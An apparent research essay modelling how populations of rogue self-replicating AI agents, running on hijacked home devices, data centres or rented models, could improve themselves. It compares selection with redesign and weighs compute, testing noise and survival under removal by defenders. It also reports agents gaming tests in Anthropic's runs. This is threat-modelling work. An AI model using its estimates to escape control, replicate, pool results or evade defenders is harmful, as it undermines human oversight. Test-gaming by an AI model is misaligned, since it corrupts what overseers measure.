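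However, the staff's agent wrote all the rewrites in this run, and it used a stronger model than the agent it was improving. In what they call an ignition test, Srikanth and colleagues gave the job of writing the rewrites to the improved agent from the middle of the run and compared it with the staff's agent in the same job. Each ran three times for 50 steps. The average final scores were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the staff's agent. The improved agent seemed to reach that level in about half as many steps, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

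Progress within the main run also did not speed up. The first two accepted rewrites came within the first six proposals, and the other five were spread over the next 79. This resembles the slowing improvement of Lenski's bacteria, though seven events are too few to establish a trend.

Testing is a large part of the difficulty. It takes far more resources than writing the rewrites, and the scores are noisy, so a rewrite can pass by luck and become the basis for later ones. Useless changes can also spread along with useful ones, as they do in a selective sweep. The final version of AIDE² contains a rule meant to stop it from choosing a solution with a lucky high score, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule over past runs, they found that it had never changed which solution was chosen.

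### What laboratories achieve with whole models

None of these systems changed the weights of the agent's model. Zhang and colleagues left that for future work because training a model takes so much computing. The measured rates of improvement for whole models therefore come from companies that build them with human staff and large data centres.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published detailed figures in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. Anthropic was reporting on its own products, and Fortune (2026) points out that the company was preparing to go public while also urging an industry-wide pause.

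In one test that resembles a redesign cycle, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. People set the goal and the measure of success, and the rise from 3 to 52 over eleven months came from a series of new models that Anthropic's staff helped to build, not from one agent improving itself.

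In another project, agents did more of the research themselves. Anthropic had them study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

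The effect on the company as a whole is harder to measure. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had quadrupled their output, but the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

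Researchers can estimate the whole field's rate of improvement from the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete ones of 12 hours. METR reported in November 2026 that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

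Companies have been spending more on computing and staff, so rapid progress doesn't show that AI is causing the acceleration. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. But in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

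Much of the disagreement is about whether choosing what to work on will remain the bottleneck. Favaro and Clark argue that most progress in AI is incremental, with researchers making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that models now do this work well. On this view, even if people keep setting the direction, each can steer far more research than before. Chen and colleagues distinguish two problems: better evaluators could help agents judge which results to trust, but not which questions are worth evaluating.

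These rates describe companies in which people choose goals, review code and pay for data centres. A lone rogue agent would have to replace all of that or do without it. If it runs on hijacked television boxes, the length of the tasks it can complete is unlikely to double every 3.6 months.

### Redesign cycles compared

The last column of the table gives the average percentage by which each cycle raised the score, so a rise from 50% to 55% counts as 10%. Each new agent or proposed rewrite counts as one cycle. The tests differ too much for this column to rank the methods, and success rates can't exceed 100%, while task length has no such limit. Only the test for notes measures part of the copying process. The scaffold rows leave out Polyglot.

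| What changes | Time or cost of one cycle | Cycles | Total gain | Average gain per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes inherited from a parent | 45 minutes on a server (estimate); 28 to 51 hours on television boxes | 4 | 45% to 84% | 17% |
| Methods shared by message | Hours | Not counted | Not measured | Not measured |
| Scaffold: AIDE² | 1.9 hours | 99 | 0.703 to 0.778 | 0.1% |
| Scaffold: Darwin Gödel Machine | 4.2 hours | 80 | 20% to 50% | 1.2% |
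| Scaffold: Group-Evolving Agents | $217 | 60 | 20% to 71%, partly from a stronger model | 2.1% |
| Scaffold: population-centred evolution | 96 million tokens | 20 | 52.0% to 72.1% | 1.6% |
| Whole models, built by companies | Months | Not counted | Task length doubles every 3.6 months | 21% per month |

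## How much of that self-improvement is open to a rogue agent?

To redesign itself without a company's support, a rogue agent has to find computing power, data, a reliable test and enough time. Its underlying model also has to be good enough to do the work, since an agent that can install a server may still be unable to train a model.

| Input | Agent on home devices | Agent in a data centre | Text-only agent on a rented model |
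|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 1/3,300 of an H100 | One chip or more | About $10 a day (assumed) |
| Data | Its own logs, the internet | Its own logs, the internet | Its own logs, the internet |
| Time for one test of copying | 28 hours or more | 45 minutes | About an hour (guess) |
| Average time before removal | 5.5 to 10.4 days | 1 day (guess) | 3 days (guess) |
| Model that does the work | Up to about 26 billion weights | 27 billion weights on one chip, GLM-5.2 on 13 or more | The best commercial models |

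Data is probably the easiest input to get. Every attempt to set up a copy leaves a log and either clearly succeeds or clearly fails, and a model can also learn from its own answers. The newsletter *Anthropic Demanded Extra Payment From OpenClaw While Acquiring a Biotech* reports that researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on programs it had written, without checking whether the programs worked. Its score on a coding test rose from 42.4% to 55.3%.

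Such gains tend to run out unless new information comes from outside. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds, and real change per round fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round restarted progress. Rogue agents would get such checks all the time, because their attempts to copy themselves succeed or fail in the real world.

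### What two million television boxes could train

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an AI agent a small model, a single H100 GPU and ten hours to raise the model's score on one test. The models have 1.7 to 4 billion weights, according to *AutoTrainess* (2026).

Together, the 133,000 agents in a full botnet would generate text only about as fast as 40 H100s. With its share of that speed, a single agent would need 3.8 years to do the ten-hour job, which the whole botnet could finish in 15 minutes if it could work as one machine.

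Training a new model takes far more computation. The usual estimate is six calculations per weight for each token of training text. Jack Clark's newsletter describes a run with 1.1 billion weights and about 100 billion tokens, which comes to 6.6 × 10^20 calculations. An H100 does perhaps 4 × 10^14 calculations per second in training, so the run would take about 460 H100-hours. A 9-billion-weight model trained on 10 trillion tokens (an assumed figure) would take about 820 times as much, or 375,000 H100-hours.

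The figure of 40 H100s is probably too high for training. The model in Anthropic's test uses about 4 billion of its weights for each token and does two calculations per weight. At the measured speed, the full botnet would do about 4 × 10^14 calculations per second, roughly what one H100 does in training. The estimates of 1 and 40 H100s differ because an H100 spends most of its time fetching weights from memory when it generates text. The boxes also spend time waiting for one another, so better scheduling might make the botnet faster. The table uses 1 and 40 H100s as the lower and upper limits for training.

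| Change | H100-hours | One agent on fifteen boxes | Full botnet as one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new scaffold, written and tested (96 million tokens) | 21 | 7.8 years | 31 minutes |
| Fine-tuning a model of up to 4 billion weights | 10 | At least 3.8 years | 15 minutes to 10 hours |
| Training a new model, 1.1 billion weights | 460 | At least 170 years | 11 hours to 19 days |
| Training a new model, 9 billion weights | 375,000 | At least 140,000 years | 13 months to 43 years |

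The times in the scaffold row assume that the model writes every token. The true times are shorter because the model only reads many of those tokens, and reading is faster than writing.

A botnet can't really work as one machine. In ordinary training, the computers repeatedly exchange corrections to the weights. For a 4-billion-weight model, these corrections take up 8 gigabytes, which would take 53 minutes to upload over a home connection. A thousand exchanges would take 37 days, even if the calculations took no time. Methods that exchange less would help, but the botnet would still have to stay coordinated while losing computers every day.

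One captured or rented data-centre chip is more useful than all this. At METR's assumed price of $2 an hour, ten H100-hours cost $20. A reader of the philosopher Maarten Boudry's blog objected that a rogue AI could not hide the computing it would need to improve itself, given what training an advanced model costs. Boudry agreed that such an AI would be in a constant fight with the security industry, as computer worms have been since the 1980s. The objection is convincing for training a new model, but $20 worth of fine-tuning on one server would be hard to notice.

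A population with 10,000 H100s could in principle train the 9-billion-weight model in about 38 hours. The chips would need fast connections to one another, and every agent would have to give up its own chip for the job. Renting the same amount of computing would cost $750,000, a small part of the $200 million a year that METR thought rogue agents might earn from fraud.

Anthropic expects that if models came to improve themselves fully, the pace would depend almost entirely on available computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control*. Economists have not settled whether more research labour can make up for less computing. Chen and colleagues describe a study of four leading laboratories in which the answer was yes under one statistical model and no under another. The answer matters less for rogue agents than for companies, because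 the agents' research labour also runs on captured or rented chips.

### Which agents could do the training?

The ten-hour budget does not cover the model that does the research, which runs on other hardware. Small models do this work badly. *AutoTrainess* reports subpar results from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is larger than the model Anthropic ran on its television boxes.

Larger models do better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports an average score on *PostTrainBench* of 32.9 for Claude Opus 4.8, and the same for GLM-5.2 using a framework built for the task. The models they were given to train started at 7.5, and the makers' own finished versions of those models scored 51.1. The agents fell well short of that even though they trained a separate model for each of the seven tests, while each maker's finished version had to take all seven.

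An agent that wants a generally better small model would therefore do better to download the finished version. Fine-tuning makes more sense for skills that companies don't teach, such as copying itself to an unfamiliar device.

All three kinds of agent can write notes. Scaffold changes are affordable for data-centre and text-only agents, though at $217 per variant, the cost in Weng and colleagues' system, one variant would use up 22 days of a text-only agent's budget, so agents would probably share the cost. Agents on home devices could afford scaffold changes only as a large group. Fine-tuning is realistic mainly for data-centre agents that can run something like GLM-5.2. Text-only agents mostly can't change the capable models they use, and a reader of *Personality Self-Replicators* doubts that these agents could do any useful fine-tuning, since they want to use the best commercial models.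 Training a competitive new model would take a large population working together for a long time.

### Small gains disappear in noise

An agent also has to know whether a change helped. Rogue agents have a better test of this than many researchers do, because they can check whether a copy starts. Chen and colleagues rank running a program to see whether it works as the most reliable test after formal proof. But the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so one trial may not be enough to tell.

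Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, though nothing about the agent had changed. To compare two versions of an agent, the number of runs that each needs is about

N = 2 × (2.8 ÷ gain)² × variance of the scores

If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, confirming a two-point gain takes 9 runs per version, and confirming a one-point gain takes 36. These counts assume a test that detects a real gain four times out of five and raises a false alarm one time in twenty. Bjarnason and colleagues' agents used an average of 426,000 tokens per task. At that rate, confirming the one-point gain would take 15 billion tokens, and the full botnet would need more than three days to write that many.

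Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Resolution Hypothesis* that agents usually fail to improve themselves because they can't tell which changes help. They ran seven self-improvement methods 1,030 times in total. In one experiment, a model wrote 100 sets of instructions for an agent, and choosing the best set for each task raised success by about 3 points more than luck could explain. Useful changes therefore existed, but the usual ways of choosing, including asking another model to judge, picked the better of two sets only about half the time.

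Some published gains are too large to be noise. Zeng and colleagues examined gains on twelve benchmarks and traced most of the largest to shortcuts, such as exploiting a grader that accepted only one answer format. Adding a single sentence to the original instructions typically reproduced 90% of the gain. After they repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. They didn't test the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its total gain of 30 points is well above the noise, but the gain from a single edit can easily be smaller than the noise.

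Whether a rogue agent can practically test a change depends on the size of the gain. By the same standard, it would need about 20 attempts with each version to tell an 84% success rate at copying from a 45% one. At 45 minutes per attempt, one agent could finish in 30 hours. Telling 85% from 84% would take about 20,600 attempts with each version, or three and a half years at the same pace. On television boxes, the two tests would take 47 days and 131 years. A large population could divide up the attempts, but its members would need a shared record they could trust.

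An agent can also notice that its test no longer tracks real improvement. Chen and colleagues describe a system called A-Evolve-Training, which fine-tuned a 30-billion-weight model over several weeks without human help. Partway through, its internal score kept reaching new highs while an outside score stayed flat. The system began to count a high internal score against a new version, and it finished eighth of about 4,000 on a public leaderboard. People had set its goal and given it the outside score. A rogue agent would need a substitute for that score, and the obvious one is how long its copies survive.

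### Survival as a test

Survival is the outcome that matters for a rogue population, but it is slow to measure. To detect a change that makes agents last 10% longer, the population would have to compare about 3,500 removals. If agents disappeared as fast as Mirai infections did when nobody was notified of them, this would require following about 4,700 agents for two weeks. A single agent can't run this test on itself, because it has only one lifetime to measure and would be gone before it could use the result.

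When an agent disappears, the others see only that its messages have stopped. Defenders may have recognised the new version, or somebody may have unplugged the machine.

A failed trial can hurt agents that took no part in it. Suppose a new version sends so much traffic that internet providers notice it, learn to recognise the whole population and start to quarantine customers. Quarantine nearly halved the average life of a Mirai infection. A cautious agent would first try changes on a machine it controls, but it would learn little from that about what defenders will notice.

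### Would an agent want a better successor?

An agent with the resources to retrain itself might still choose not to. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Salib (2024) argues that an improved AI threatens the AI that made it, for the same reasons that a very capable AI threatens people. The economist Joshua Gans earlier reached a similar conclusion with formal models, but he assumed that an AI could improve itself only by building specialised helpers for gaining power. Salib drops that assumption.

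Salib's main example is an AI whose training rewards it for making paper clips. Because it earned its rewards by bending metal, it comes to value bending for its own sake. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient, and comes to value casting. It makes more paper clips, but the first AI wanted bent metal and now has a stronger rival for the supply of metal. The first AI could easily copy the reward, which is written in code, but its own values are hard to copy because they are spread across billions of weights that nobody can yet read.

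Whether an AI holds back then depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the danger in doing so, and passing its goals on to a successor. Salib expects AIs to see the danger first and to learn to pass on their goals last, so they would pause at roughly human ability until they could pass on their goals. He thinks they could also agree to wait, because there would be few of them at first, they could show one another their code, and identical copies could predict each other.

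The argument depends on an AI having goals to protect. Boudry, answering another reader, argues that preferences about the state of the world don't come automatically with intelligence and that programmers or selection have to put them there. The reader replied that complex tasks make wanting the outcome almost unavoidable. An agent that keeps copying itself at least acts as if it had an aim, but that aim may be a line in its prompt, which it can pass on exactly. A new model might interpret the line differently, but this is a smaller problem than the one Salib describes.

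There is also some evidence that an AI can pass on learned traits. In *Persona self replication experiment*, a character that had emerged in conversations with GPT-4o directed its own transfer to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, using fine-tuning services and help from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also transferred itself to a Llama model with 70 billion weights, though less faithfully. Its own list of what to preserve worked better than one made with researchers' guidance. This was an easy case, since neither new host was much more capable than the old one, and a copy can have a recognisable character without having the same goals. Still, the experiment suggests that an AI may be able to pass on its traits to some degree without first solving the problem completely.

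As evidence that AIs will see the danger early, Salib points out that GPT-4 could already explain it. But an AI that can explain a danger when asked won't necessarily stop because of it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, has no step that checks whether an edit has changed the new agent's goals. Salib excludes systems with no model of their own goals, and a rogue agent could well be one of them.

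For a rogue population, the least convincing part of the argument is that the agents would agree to wait. A population of 133,000 is large, and a single lineage that went ahead with self-improvement would break the agreement. The agents also couldn't stop laboratories from improving AI, although Salib imagines very capable AIs sabotaging human research. Reluctance doesn't slow blind selection either, because no agent chooses the changes. Salib mentions improvement through outside selection pressure but considers it less reliable than research.

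### Edits to notes and tools

Salib's argument is much weaker when applied to changes in an agent's notes and tools. These changes leave the weights alone, so the agent keeps whatever values it learned in training. It can also read the edit, test it and undo it. Salib concedes that the conflict of goals is clearest when an AI trains a new model or retrains itself. He considers exact copies a milder case, in which rivalry arises if each copy wants to do the work itself. A commenter on *Adaptive agentic worms are here* adds that a swarm could explore many prompts and scaffolds without changing its weights, much as human culture advanced while the brain stayed nearly the same.

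Some risk remains, because an agent's behaviour can drift even if its weights don't change. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examines drift through changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how memory can cause it. The agent stores actions that earned good feedback and later uses them as a guide in situations that seem similar. For example, an agent might note that skipping a safety check made one installation faster. Its copies could then find the note, skip similar checks elsewhere and record further successes. After enough such notes, the agents may behave in ways the first one would have rejected.

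An agent that worried about its successor's goals would therefore have some reason to check its notes too. But it is less likely to worry about changes to its notes, because each edit is small and looks harmless. The worry Salib describes may well delay new weights, but it gives little reason to expect agents to stop improving their notes and tools.

### Downloading a better model

A rogue agent can also improve by replacing its model with a better one that a laboratory has released, which gives it the benefit of training it could never afford. The agent chooses the new model but other people designed it, so this is neither blind selection nor self-redesign.

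Small open models are improving quickly. The 27-billion-weight Qwen model that did best at copying itself in Palisade Research's tests ran on a single A100, an older data-centre chip. It outdid a 122-billion-weight model from the previous version of the series. On this one task, it also equalled GPT-5.4 and beat the best commercial models from about a year before, including GPT-5, which had never succeeded.

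Anthropic's projection for home devices at the end of 2026 extends the past trend in a general index of AI ability, as Tom's Hardware explains. It implies that a model with about 30 billion weights will soon match the ability that in October required GLM-5.2, a model about 25 times as large.

If small open models stay about a year behind the best ones, they improve at the same rate. METR's doubling time for the length of tasks models can complete implies a tenfold rise per year, so an agent that changed models every six months would roughly triple its task length each time. This estimate is based on the best models and may be too high for small ones, which can do well on one task and lag on others. The gains would also come in jumps, because the models don't change between releases.

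Replacing a model takes far less time and computation than training one. A 27-billion-weight model compressed to 13.5 gigabytes downloads in 90 minutes at 20 megabits per second. The agent keeps its notes and scaffold, though it may have to adjust them. On television boxes, setting up the new model could take another day or more, and a model that needs more memory than the old one would need more boxes. The download could also expose the agent. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* lists multi-gigabyte transfers among the signs by which defenders could spot a replicating AI. Text-only agents avoid the download because they can switch models by changing one setting.

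Salib's worry applies more strongly here than to fine-tuning, because strangers trained the new model for their own purposes. It might read the agent's notes and refuse to continue. The agent could test the new model on a few tasks before switching, or fine-tune it to be more like the old one, but a model that cooperates in a short trial may still behave differently later.

The pace of this route depends on the laboratories. If they stopped releasing weights, rogue agents could still switch to the best model already in circulation that fits their hardware, but after that they would have nothing better to download.

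## Which process is faster when both run in the same population?

Selection improves a population once per generation, and redesign improves it once per cycle. A fair comparison has to start both with the same population and require the same improvement. Lo and Zhao's model, from November 2026, compares selection, inherited learning and directed search in this way, by the number of generations each takes to recover after the environment changes.

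### Growth lost by behaving wrongly

In every generation of the model, the environment is in one of two states, and each agent takes one of two actions. Action a works in the first state and action b in the second. An agent leaves m copies if its action works and none if it fails. For a rogue population, the actions could be two routes to new machines. Defenders block one route in each generation, and the agents have to choose a route before they know which one is blocked.

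All agents face the same state, so a lineage that always used route a would die out the first time defenders blocked it. A large lineage whose agents each pick route a with probability f avoids this. It grows by a factor of m × f when a is open and m × (1 − f) when b is open. If a is open with probability p, the average logarithm of the growth factor is

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

where log is the natural logarithm. This is highest when f = p, so the best lineage uses each route as often as it is open. Lo and Zhao call the shortfall from this maximum growth regret:

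regret = p log(p ÷ f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − f))

The same formula gives the growth a gambler loses by betting on the wrong odds. Near the optimum, regret rises with the square of the error, so an agent that halves its error cuts its regret by about three quarters.

In Lo and Zhao's numerical example, put in these terms, route a is open 40% of the time until the environment shifts and 60% of the time afterwards. Most agents still use it 40% of the time, which gives them a regret of 0.081. One agent in 10,000, the fit variant, already uses it 60% of the time and has no regret. The difference in regret, Δ, is the fit variant's growth advantage per generation. It equals ln(1 + s), where s is the selection coefficient, so a Δ of 0.081 means an s of about 0.08.

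### Three speeds from one starting point

Under selection alone, no agent changes its behaviour. The ratio of fit agents to unfit ones rises by a factor of 1.5 in each generation when route a is open and falls by the same factor when it is blocked. Since a is open 60% of the time, the ratio grows by a net factor of 1.5 every five generations on average. The population's regret falls to 1% of its initial value when the fit variant makes up roughly nine tenths of the population. Starting from 1 in 10,000, reaching that share takes 29 net increases by a factor of 1.5, or 145 generations at the average rate.

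Inherited learning lets the unfit agents improve too. In each generation they close a fraction λ of the gap between their behaviour and the optimum, and their copies start from there. With λ = 0.1, their use of route a rises from 40% to 42%, then to 43.8%. After 22 generations less than a tenth of the gap remains, and regret is down to 1%.

Directed search adds a step before the learning. The agent makes n variants of itself, and each closes a random fraction of the gap to the optimum, between zero and ρ. An outside evaluator identifies the variant closest to the optimum, which then learns as before. With ρ = 0.5 and one variant per generation, the search step closes a quarter of the gap on average, and regret falls to 1% in 6.2 generations.

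| Process | Long-run rate at which regret falls | Rate in the example | Generations to 10% | To 1% | To 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 2Δ | 0.162 | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Inherited learning | −2 log(1 − λ) | 0.211 | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Directed search, one variant | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2G | 0.824 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |

The rates are exponential, so a rate of 0.162 means that regret eventually falls by about 15% per generation, 0.211 means 19% and 0.824 means 56%. Each formula contains a 2 because regret depends on the square of the error. G, the search step's contribution, is the average of −log(1 − ρU), where U is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. For one variant and ρ = 0.5, G is 1 − log 2, or 0.307.

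With only one variant, the evaluator has nothing to choose between, so the drop from 22 generations to 6.2 comes entirely from the assumption that an attempt closes a quarter of the gap on average. If an attempt could close at most a tenth of the gap (ρ = 0.1), directed search would take about 15 generations.

Choosing among more variants brings diminishing returns. Two variants per generation bring the time down to 4.9 generations, ten to 3.9 and twenty to about 3.7. No variant can close more than half the gap, so extra variants only make it likelier that one comes close to that limit. If ρ were 1, the gain from extra variants would have no limit, but it would grow only with the logarithm of their number.

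### The wait for a rare variant

In the long run, inherited learning reduces regret only 30% faster than selection does, yet selection takes more than six times as long to reach 1% of the initial regret. Most of the difference comes from the period when the fit variant is rare. The variant needs about 114 of the 145 generations to reach half the population, and for most of that time the population's average behaviour hardly changes. Once the variant is common, selection takes only another 15 generations to cut regret from 1% to 0.1% of its initial level, compared with 11 for learning.

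Every tenfold drop in the variant's starting share adds log(10) ÷ Δ generations, or about 28 in the example. A variant that starts in one agent per million needs about 200 generations, compared with about 40 if it starts in half the population. Learning has no such delay, because the agents that behave wrongly improve themselves rather than being replaced. It works even if no agent starts with the right behaviour, in which case selection has no effect.

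Learning also takes away the fit variant's advantage. With λ = 0.1, the variant's share would typically rise only from 0.010% to about 0.015% before the other agents had nearly caught up. Selection continues throughout, but the differences in fitness soon become too small for it to have much effect.

Learning is faster in the long run only if λ is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ). This is because selection eventually multiplies the share of unfit agents by e^(−Δ) each generation, while learning multiplies the error by 1 − λ. In the example, the threshold is 0.078, so a λ of 0.1 only just exceeds it.

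Below the threshold, learning can slow the population's improvement. With λ = 0.01, the population takes 223 generations to reach 1%, compared with 145 for selection without learning. The unfit agents improve too slowly to reach the optimum soon, but fast enough to shrink the fit variant's advantage before it has spread. In a typical run, the variant would stall at under 1% of the population, and the slow learners would have to cover nearly all of the distance to the optimum themselves.

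The stronger selection is, the faster learning must be to beat it. At Δ = 0.7, where the fit variant leaves twice as many copies as the rest, learning has to close more than half the gap in every generation. Anthropic's experiment with inherited notes gives a rough idea of whether agents could do this. The copies' shortfall from perfect success fell from 55 points to 16, or about 27% per hand-over. If success rates behave like the errors in the model, notes of this quality would beat selection when the fit variant leaves up to about 36% more copies per generation, but not when it leaves twice as many.

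### When most attempts fail

The model may overstate the speed of selection because it leaves out mutation and assumes that the right variant already exists when the environment shifts. Suppose one new agent in 100,000 carries a useful mutation with s = 0.2. In Desai and Fisher's model of competing mutations, a population of 10,000 would wait about 50 generations for one that survives its early risk of dying out and begins to spread. If side effects of edited notes supply useful changes a hundred times as often, as an earlier estimate supposed, the wait almost disappears.

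The assumptions about search favour redesign more heavily. In the model, every attempt moves towards the optimum, by a large or small amount, and the evaluator knows where the optimum is. Real agents often try things that don't work. Digital Trends' *Anthropic just showed an early version of self-improving AI* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the behaviour of an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet tested more than 50 ideas in about 60 hours before settling on one training method, which used about 2,400 examples. The method brought the early model much closer to the finished Opus 4.8 on the ten behaviour problems in the test.

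In the model's terms, one attempt took a little over an hour and one adopted change took two and a half days. People had supplied the goal and the computers, and had judged whether the result was good enough. Across the wider experiment, Anthropic found cheating in 39 of 1,601 automated runs (2.4%), with some agents gaming the tests. Cheating probably slowed progress less than honest failure did.

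Other changes pass their test but don't help where they are needed. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that Anthropic's agents scored 97% with their method for getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one, but that when Anthropic applied the method to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the result improved by only 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. On new tasks with small models, the method scored 94% in mathematics but only 47% in programming. An agent that adopted such a change would count it as progress even though its real error stayed almost the same, and a consistently wrong evaluator would do even more damage.

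One simple way to add a success rate to the model is to assume that agents discard every change that doesn't help, and that the helpful ones close a quarter of the gap on average, as before. This version omits the automatic learning step because that step also always moves in the right direction. The agents then need about 8 successful changes to bring regret down to 1%. The research agent AIDE² accepted 7 of 99 proposed rewrites of its code, and at that rate 8 successes take about 116 attempts. Redesign's advantage over selection shrinks from 145 against 6.2 to 145 against 116.

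That rate may be too pessimistic for a rogue agent. AIDE² started from a program that already worked well. If a rogue agent's setup program crashes on every television box, the agent has an obvious fault to fix and an error message to start from.

### Hourly breeding against weekly redesign

Lo and Zhao give all three processes the same generation length. For rogue agents, a generation and a redesign cycle could differ greatly in length, so a comparison has to multiply the number of each by its duration. In the example, selection needs 145 generations and directed search needs 6.2 cycles, so selection is faster if one redesign cycle lasts longer than about 23 generations (145 ÷ 6.2). If agents bred every hour and redesigned themselves once a week, selection would finish in 6 days and redesign in 43.

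The break-even ratio is different when the conditions change:

| Case | Generations of selection | Redesign cycles | Break-even length of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lo and Zhao's example | 145 | 6.2 | 23 generations |
| Fit variant starts at 1 in a million | 200 | 6.2 | 32 generations |
| Fit variant starts in half the population | 40 | 6.2 | 6 generations |
| Fit variant leaves twice as many copies (Δ = 0.7) | About 17 | 6.2 | 3 generations |
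| Only 7 in 99 attempts help, without inherited learning | 145 | 116 | 1.25 generations |

Redesign can take the longest and still beat selection when the right variant is rare, because selection then needs a long time to make that variant common. The time limit is tightest when most redesign attempts fail, since each attempt can then take hardly longer than a generation if redesign is to finish first.

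The length of a cycle also depends on how the agent tests its variants. If it tests them all at once, as OpenAI did when it put about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem and had a solution in about 88 hours, extra variants need not lengthen the cycle. If it tests them one after another, each makes the cycle longer. When each variant adds 5% to the length of a cycle and λ = 0.1, Lo and Zhao calculate that the best number of variants is five if one attempt can close up to half the gap, three if it can close up to a fifth, and zero if it can close at most half a percent. Tests of copying take longer than this. If testing one variant took as long as the rest of the cycle, the best number in the example would be one.

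Agents can copy themselves about once an hour, at least in a laboratory. In the longest chain that Palisade Research ran on separate servers, a Qwen model made three successive copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or one every 54 minutes. The servers were in four countries, and nobody stepped in after the first prompt. In a separate series of tests with a larger Qwen model, copies managed to make further copies in only 9% of attempts at the second step and 6% at the third, so the typical time between successful copies would be longer.

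However, a rogue population couldn't keep up this pace for 145 generations. If it doubled each time, it would need more than 10^43 machines. Once it fills the available hardware, the generation time equals the average lifetime, so hourly generations would require defenders to remove the average agent within an hour. Selection clearly beats weekly redesign only if the population loses nearly all its members every few hours and still replaces them.

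### The three scenarios in days

In a full population, the earlier estimates put the generation time at seven days on home devices, one day in data centres and three days for text-only agents that rent their models. The advantage s was 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose that a single agent has the favourable variant and that its line survives the first few generations. To reach nine tenths of a population of N, it needs

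(log N + log 9) ÷ log(1 + s) generations

This comes to 147 generations on home devices, 63 in data centres and 138 for text-only agents.

Suppose each redesign cycle tests one large fix, such as one that would raise the success rate of copying from 45% to 84%. Confirming the fix takes 40 attempts. One agent would need 47 days to make them at the fastest speed Tom's Hardware gives for television boxes, 30 hours in a data centre, or 40 hours if the agent is text-only. On television boxes or in a data centre, the agent would probably be gone before it finished and would have to pass its records to a copy, so the table refers to a line of agents. The last column assumes that 40 agents make one attempt each and pool the results.

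| Scenario | Selection | Redesign by one line, as in the model (6.2 cycles) | Redesign by one line, 7 in 99 changes help | Redesign by 40 agents together, 7 in 99 help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, on home devices | 1,030 days | 290 days | 5,400 days | 135 days |
| Fast, in data centres | 63 days | 8 days | 145 days | 4 days |
| Text-only, using rented models | 410 days | 10 days | 190 days | 5 days |

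Redesign is most clearly faster for text-only agents. It is faster in every column because these agents can test a change in under two days, while a generation takes three. Redesign within a single line of agents would be faster than selection even if only about 1 change in 30 helped.

On home devices, which process is faster depends on whether the agents work together. For a line working alone, redesign is faster than selection only if more than a third of its changes help, because each test takes most of seven weeks. If forty agents share the tests, a cycle takes 28 hours, and redesign is much faster even at the success rate of AIDE². These times exclude the work of writing each change, which is slow on television boxes, so the margin would be smaller in practice.

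The two processes are closest in speed in the data-centre scenario, because one-day generations and a 20% advantage make selection unusually fast. A line working alone matches selection only if about one in six of its changes helps. The 63-day estimate for selection assumes that the favourable variant already exists. Waiting 50 generations for it would raise the total to 113 days, which is still less than the 145 days that a line working alone needs at the lower success rate.

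In data centres, redesign is faster than selection only if each cycle takes less than 10 days, compared with 67 for text-only agents and 166 on home devices. Sonnet's two and a half days per adopted training method would be fast enough in all three scenarios if rogue agents had comparable computers. Building whole models takes longer. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models among the findings of METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic's internal research. The models finished training in July, in August to September and in September to October 2026, so roughly a month or more apart. A population in data centres that could improve only at this pace would change more through selection. Anthropic also had people in charge of the process and far more hardware than the data-centre scenario allows.

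The size of the improvement matters as much as the scenario. Forty attempts are enough to confirm a very large gain, but selection also acts on small ones. Confirming a change that raises the success rate of copying from 50% to 55%, a 10% relative advantage, takes about 3,100 attempts. A single line on television boxes would need ten years to make that many, while selection would spread the change through the whole population in under three years. If 3,100 agents made one attempt each and reported the results honestly, they would have the answer in little more than a day.

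Selection makes this kind of comparison without any records, because every agent's survival or removal affects the makeup of the next generation. It is therefore faster at making small improvements among agents that don't communicate. Redesign is faster at fixing large, visible faults, and at making improvements of almost any size once many agents can trust a common record.

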